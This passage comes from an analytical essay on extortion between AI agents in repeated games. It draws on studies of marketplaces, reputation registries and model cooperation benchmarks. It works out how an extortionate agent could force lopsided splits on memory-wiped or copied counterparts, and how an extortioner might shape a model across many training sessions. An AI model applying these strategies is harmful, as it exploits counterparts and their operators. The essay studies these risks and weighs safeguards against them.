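Some people seem to protect themselves from AI partners in a similar way. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play with GPT-5.2 at w = 0.8 and chat with it, either before every round or only at the start of each game. Cooperation levelled off at about 82%, whereas pairs of people in an earlier study came close to full cooperation. People who chatted only at the start favoured Grim. With these payoffs, an extortioner could have forced any ratio above about 2.1, but a player who kept to Grim would have stopped cooperating after the extortioner's first defection.

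The networks of Weis and colleagues were open to extortion because they looked for the best reply. Recent models may be moving toward the same behavior. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including some from Google's Gemini 3 family, and all of them consistently defected in social dilemmas that lasted a single round. When the game was repeated with the same partner or had other mechanisms to support cooperation, the models cooperated more, and they explained most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest. An extortioner relies on this reasoning, but *CoopEval* matched the models with each other, not with an extortioner.

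Models that look for the best reply might still refuse unequal terms if they expect to win better ones, and they might also extort weaker opponents themselves. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that the highest scorers in a tournament of 204 classical strategies behaved extortionately towards many lower-ranked strategies, but not towards each other. The strategies that won the most matches often became stuck in mutual defection. To do as well as the highest scorers, an agent would have to work out early which opponents will give in, and a short encounter leaves few rounds for this.

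## What does the threshold imply for deployed AI agents?

With the standard payoffs, an agent can force an exact extortionate ratio only if the chance of another round, w, is above 1/2. The model assumes that w is given and that each player can identify its opponent. In deployment, w is not given, and an agent may be one of thousands of copies, change its name or keep no memory between sessions. Applying the threshold therefore requires deciding what counts as another round with the same opponent.

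### Who is the same opponent?

An extortioner only has to recognise its target and remember the last round. The proof by addition uses only the extortioner's responses, so the payoff relation holds even if the target remembers nothing. Suppose a supplier's agent deals with a purchasing agent whose operator wipes its memory after every order. If the supplier's agent keeps a note of the last order, the orders form one repeated game, and the supplier's agent can hold the purchaser's surplus to a third of its own. Wiping the memory affects only whether the purchasing agent gives in. That agent can't connect a concession with a repayment in a later session, so it will learn to concede only if its developers' training links the two.

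The same reasoning applies if a retailer runs fifty copies of one purchasing agent. X can treat the copies as a single opponent and respond to each one according to what the previous copy did. The ratio then holds between X's surplus and the retailer's total surplus across all the copies.

Y might take a new name to escape its record. This gains it nothing against an exact extortioner, which opens by defecting against every newcomer. Against tit-for-tat, a defector could collect 5 points, change its name and collect 5 more. If agents can easily change names, this therefore undermines reciprocity without protecting anyone from extortion. X could also change its name to avoid repaying a concession.

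New names are easy to get in practice. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied x402, a protocol through which software agents pay for data and computing with digital dollars. One operator can control many x402 wallets, and the payment record doesn't show who controls them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.7% of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate content, which could mean that one owner was running several accounts.

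*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, software version, wallet authority and past behaviour. That would stop a cheat from starting again under a new identity, but it would also help an extortioner recognise its target.

### What sets the chance of another round?

Let s be the chance of another round within the same session, and m the chance that the pair meets again after a session ends. If both stay constant and X recognises Y,

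w = s + (1 − s)m.

With s = 0.4 and no further meetings, X can't force any exact extortionate ratio. If the pair has an even chance of meeting again, w rises to 0.7, which is just enough for X to force a ratio of three to one. Ending sessions early therefore does little to prevent extortion if the same parties keep meeting.

In an open market, w depends on the number of possible counterparts. Suppose each deal is a single round, Y is equally likely to meet any of N counterparts, and Y expects to make M more deals before it retires. If its chance of retiring is the same after every deal, then w, the chance that it meets its present counterpart again, is M/(M + N). Exact extortion then requires Y to expect more future deals than there are counterparts. With 100 counterparts, w is 1/3 for an agent that expects 50 more deals and 0.8 for one that expects 400. A market with fewer counterparts is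 therefore more open to extortion, though reciprocity also works better there.

When there is a budget or deadline, one or both agents may know which round is last. X then can't force an exact ratio but can come close, as in the earlier ten-delivery example.

### When a provider learns from many short sessions

Resetting each session limits what one copy of a model can learn, but the model's provider may train it on the results of thousands of sessions. X could then influence the model across many sessions, even though each one looks too short for extortion.

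Suppose w is 0.4 within a session and X uses the turn-taking rule, so that each concession gains Y 0.6 points on average. X can repay only 40% of concessions, so a learner needs to make about 43 of them before the expected gain is twice the standard error. A customer with ten sessions a year would probably not notice the pattern, but a provider that pools all its customers' sessions could detect it quickly.

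This is harder for X if the model can't tell its counterparts apart. In that case, if every counterpart except X always defects, conceding raises the model's average score only if X takes part in more than 62.5% of its sessions. The training also has to credit a concession with the gain it brings. If that gain comes in a later session and the provider scores each session separately, the model will learn to defect.

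These figures are calculations, and the closest experimental evidence comes from Meulemans and colleagues, whose agent learned to extort a naive learner over 20 encounters of ten rounds. Whether anyone could do this to a commercial model through its provider's training is conjecture.

### How long do agents' dealings last?

Most contacts between agents on Moltbook are brief. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 days of activity. Of 1.15 million pairs in which one agent responded to another, only 3.3% had responses in both directions. In 85.6% of the threads that had comments, no comment received a reply. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% were last active more than two days before the data ended.

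These figures don't estimate w for agents with something at stake, because Moltbook's agents had no memory across sessions and nothing to gain from continuing a conversation. They posted because they were following an instruction file that they fetched every 30 minutes, and their behaviour shifted when the platform changed the file.

Payment data seem to show the opposite. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them. Buyers made about 690 payments each, averaging 5 cents per payment, and the paper describes the market as one of repeated small purchases.

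But Ling and colleagues examined 280 days of payments on the same blockchain and found that most didn't pass between independent parties. They classed 21% as fictitious and another 64% as internal to a cluster of linked wallets, which left 15% that might be independent. Neither study reports how often an independent buyer returns to the same seller, which is needed to estimate w.

There is better evidence on unequal outcomes, though it doesn't come from extortion. In Project Deal, Anthropic also ran versions of its market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others had Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling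 an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

A lopsided split is therefore not in itself a sign of extortion, and people may not notice one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) runs 2,160 supply-chain negotiations with nine models and compares the results with the division of surplus that a game-theoretic equilibrium predicts. This kind of benchmark is useful because a more patient party can get better terms without extorting anyone. Detecting extortion would also require varying one agent's behaviour and checking whether the ratio between the two surpluses stayed the same.

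### Private payoffs and misread moves

X has to know both players' payoffs to force a chosen ratio. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market for AI agents, customers' agents start without knowing the prices, and businesses' agents don't know the customers' budgets. In such a market, X would have to estimate the payoffs, and if it estimated wrongly, it would generally force a different ratio or none at all.

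Some of an agent's costs may stay hidden from its opponent throughout their interaction. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) studies a game in which each player has a private inclination to cooperate or defect, and a cost for acting against it. The paper proves that no zero-determinant strategy exists in this game, but that under certain conditions a player can still keep a combination of the two payoffs above or below a chosen level. Hidden costs may therefore prevent an agent from fixing such a combination exactly while still letting it set a bound, though the result covers only games that never end.

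X also has to read the target's moves correctly. In a real task, a buyer may mistake a careful job for a careless one, or the reverse. To extort, X must never cooperate after mutual defection, but must sometimes cooperate after it has defected and the target has cooperated. If X occasionally mistakes the target's defection for cooperation, it can't meet both requirements. However rare these mistakes are, X then can't enforce an exact ratio between surpluses measured from the mutual-defection payoff.

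If X sometimes misreads the target's moves, it can still force a ratio, but one measured from a slightly higher baseline. Suppose X misreads 5% of the moves at random in an endless game. The lowest baseline from which it can force three to one rises from 1 to 1.19. Against full cooperation, X averages 3.66 and the target 2.02, compared with 3.73 and 1.91 without errors. If the target always defects, it averages 1.12 and X 0.97, so X is no longer guaranteed to score at least as much as the target. Occasional errors weaken extortion in this example, but the target still gains almost as much by cooperating fully as it would without them.

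In many real transactions, the parties also don't act simultaneously. Jin and colleagues found that developers dealt with failed x402 payments by withholding the service until the payment had gone through, so the buyer moves first and the seller responds. Govaert and Cao (2019) note in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* that other researchers have extended zero-determinant strategies to games in which players take turns and to games with observation errors. Control is therefore possible without simultaneous moves, but the threshold of 1/2 may not apply.

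### Groups of more than two

Govaert and Cao derive thresholds for groups. In one of their examples, a public goods game, five players each decide whether to contribute 1 unit to a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each contribution returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. Each player's net payoff is 1 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does.

Suppose X wants twice the average payoff of the other four players, and keeps a running total of its own payoff minus twice that average. When another player contributes, X gains 0.4 and the average of the four rises by 0.15, so the total rises by 0.1. When X contributes, it loses 0.6 and the others gain 0.4 each, so the total falls by 1.4. If all four others contribute, the total rises by 0.4. X can cancel this rise by contributing in the next round if 1.4w is at least 0.4, so w must be at least 2/7, which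 corresponds to 1.4 expected rounds. Govaert and Cao's formula gives the same threshold.

The threshold falls to zero for an extortion factor of 8/3. X can force this factor in a single round by never contributing, because each contribution by another player gives X 0.4 and raises the others' average payoff by only 0.15. X cannot force a higher factor in this game, even in endless play, whereas the two-player prisoner's dilemma has no upper limit.

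However, such low thresholds don't mean that the others will give in. In the two-to-one case, that depends more on who owns them than on how long the game lasts. A player who contributes loses 0.6, and X responds with only 1/14 of a contribution, which is worth about 0.03 to that player. Four separate self-interested agents therefore have no reason to contribute. If one operator owns all four, it has a reason to contribute because each contribution gains it 0.6 in total even before X responds, although X still gets twice the average of the operator's agents.

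### When many agents run the same rule

Two agents that run the same extortionate rule earn only 1 point each in every round, whatever w is. This helps explain why extortion didn't last in the larger populations simulated by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund and by Stewart and Plotkin.

The same effect limits how widely a provider could profitably deploy such a rule. Suppose every other agent in the market gives in completely. A three-to-one extortioner then averages 3.73 points against those agents and 1 against its own copies, so it earns more than the 3 points from steady mutual cooperation only if fewer than 27% of its opponents are copies. The limit is lower if some of the other agents refuse to give in. The provider could avoid the problem by having its agents recognise each other and cooperate, but that requires an identity check that outsiders can't fake.

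In larger groups, agents can get stuck in mutual extortion. Under Govaert and Cao's conditions, if all five players in the public goods game use the same extortionate rule with a factor of at least 4/3, none of them gains by changing strategy, even though they all get nothing. In a pair, each extortioner gains by cooperating more, which is how the agents trained by Weis and colleagues escaped mutual extortion.

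Many markets also have two sides, and if sellers' agents deal only with buyers' agents, an extortionate seller never meets a copy of itself. In the closest model, Hilbe and colleagues simulated separate populations of hosts and symbionts, and the side that evolved more slowly came to extort the other. By analogy, sellers whose agents rarely change might gain an advantage over buyers whose agents update often. This is a conjecture that none of the experiments with AI agents described here tested.

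### Shorter dealings or other safeguards?

A platform could prevent exact extortion by keeping w below 1/2. With the standard payoffs, permanent retaliation would then no longer deter defection either. Some ways of extracting an unequal share would remain, because taking turns and similar rules still work down to w = 1/5.

Less drastic shortening may have little effect on cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma at w = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and found that repetition supported cooperation about equally well at all three. But all three values permit exact extortion. At w = 0.7, X can still force any ratio above about 2.9 to one.

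**Freedom to leave.** If Y can leave at any time and get a fixed payoff per round elsewhere, it has no reason to accept terms that give it less. But a defector can also leave to avoid retaliation, so reciprocity needs a higher w too. The table shows both effects for the standard payoffs.

| What Y can earn elsewhere, per round | Lowest w at which retaliation deters defection | Lowest w for exact extortion that Y would accept |
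|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | just above 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A good alternative for Y therefore creates a narrow range of w in which reciprocity works and Y would refuse any exact extortion. The range is probably too narrow for a platform to aim at, since nobody knows w that precisely. The direct effect on X's income is more useful, because each extra point Y could earn elsewhere lowers the most a committed extortioner can average by 2/3 of a point.

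This helps only agents that look for alternatives. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, most models contacted a small fraction of the available businesses, however many the search returned. All the models favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better offer. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better. Freedom to leave can also favour the extortioner, as it did in the human experiment where some players could have their partners replaced.

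**Reputation.** Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice could still reward good behaviour if they knew how a partner had treated others. In principle, a platform could then keep each pair's dealings short without giving up reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much models cooperated under various arrangements, on a scale from universal defection (0) to full cooperation (1), averaged over four games. The models scored 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, but only 0.32 with reputation, and 0.23 when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

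Existing reputation systems are also easy to manipulate. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents' identities and ratings, on three blockchains. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had no proof of payment or link to a task. One more top rating, costing between a quarter of a cent and 6 cents, was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated because their wallets' first funds came from a common source. The true share may be lower, since Ling and colleagues point out that legitimate wallet providers also fund their customers' agents from a single account.

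Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings tied to a real transaction, using medians instead of averages, and making influence more expensive. These changes would make ratings harder to fake, but honest ratings might still miss extortion. Participants in Project Deal rated unequal deals as fair, and a target that gives in to extortion earns more than it would by always defecting.

**Binding agreements.** In the same experiments, the models reached 0.80 with contracts that specified payments between the players, the best result of any arrangement. They reached 0.70 with mediators to which they could delegate their moves, and 0.07 without any such arrangement. Contracts and mediators can support cooperation in a single round, so a platform that used them could keep w low without relying on retaliation.

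But an agreement can be unequal. Under contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The models in this experiment all proposed contracts, voted on them and could reject the winning contract. If only one side could draft the terms, the negotiation would be close to an ultimatum game. A contract also needs someone to verify what each agent did and to enforce the payments.

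An operator could give its agent a fixed policy of ending cooperation with any partner that keeps taking more than a set share. This requires no platform or registry, but unless the extortioner then offers better terms or goes elsewhere, the agent earns less than it would by giving in.

A provider with many copies of an agent is in a stronger position to refuse extortion than a single operator. If all the copies refuse, extortioners that learn from experience have many chances to discover that the model doesn't give in. The benefits of refusing might then outweigh the losses, even if each pair of agents meets only briefly. This is the reverse of an extortioner shaping a model through its provider's training, and neither effect has been tested.

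Refusal also requires the agent to judge correctly when terms are bad. A strict policy such as Grim permanently ends cooperation after one misread move, while a forgiving one lets an extortioner take a little more. Language models may accept too readily. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they accepted most offers they received, while agents programmed to maximize their surplus often refused.
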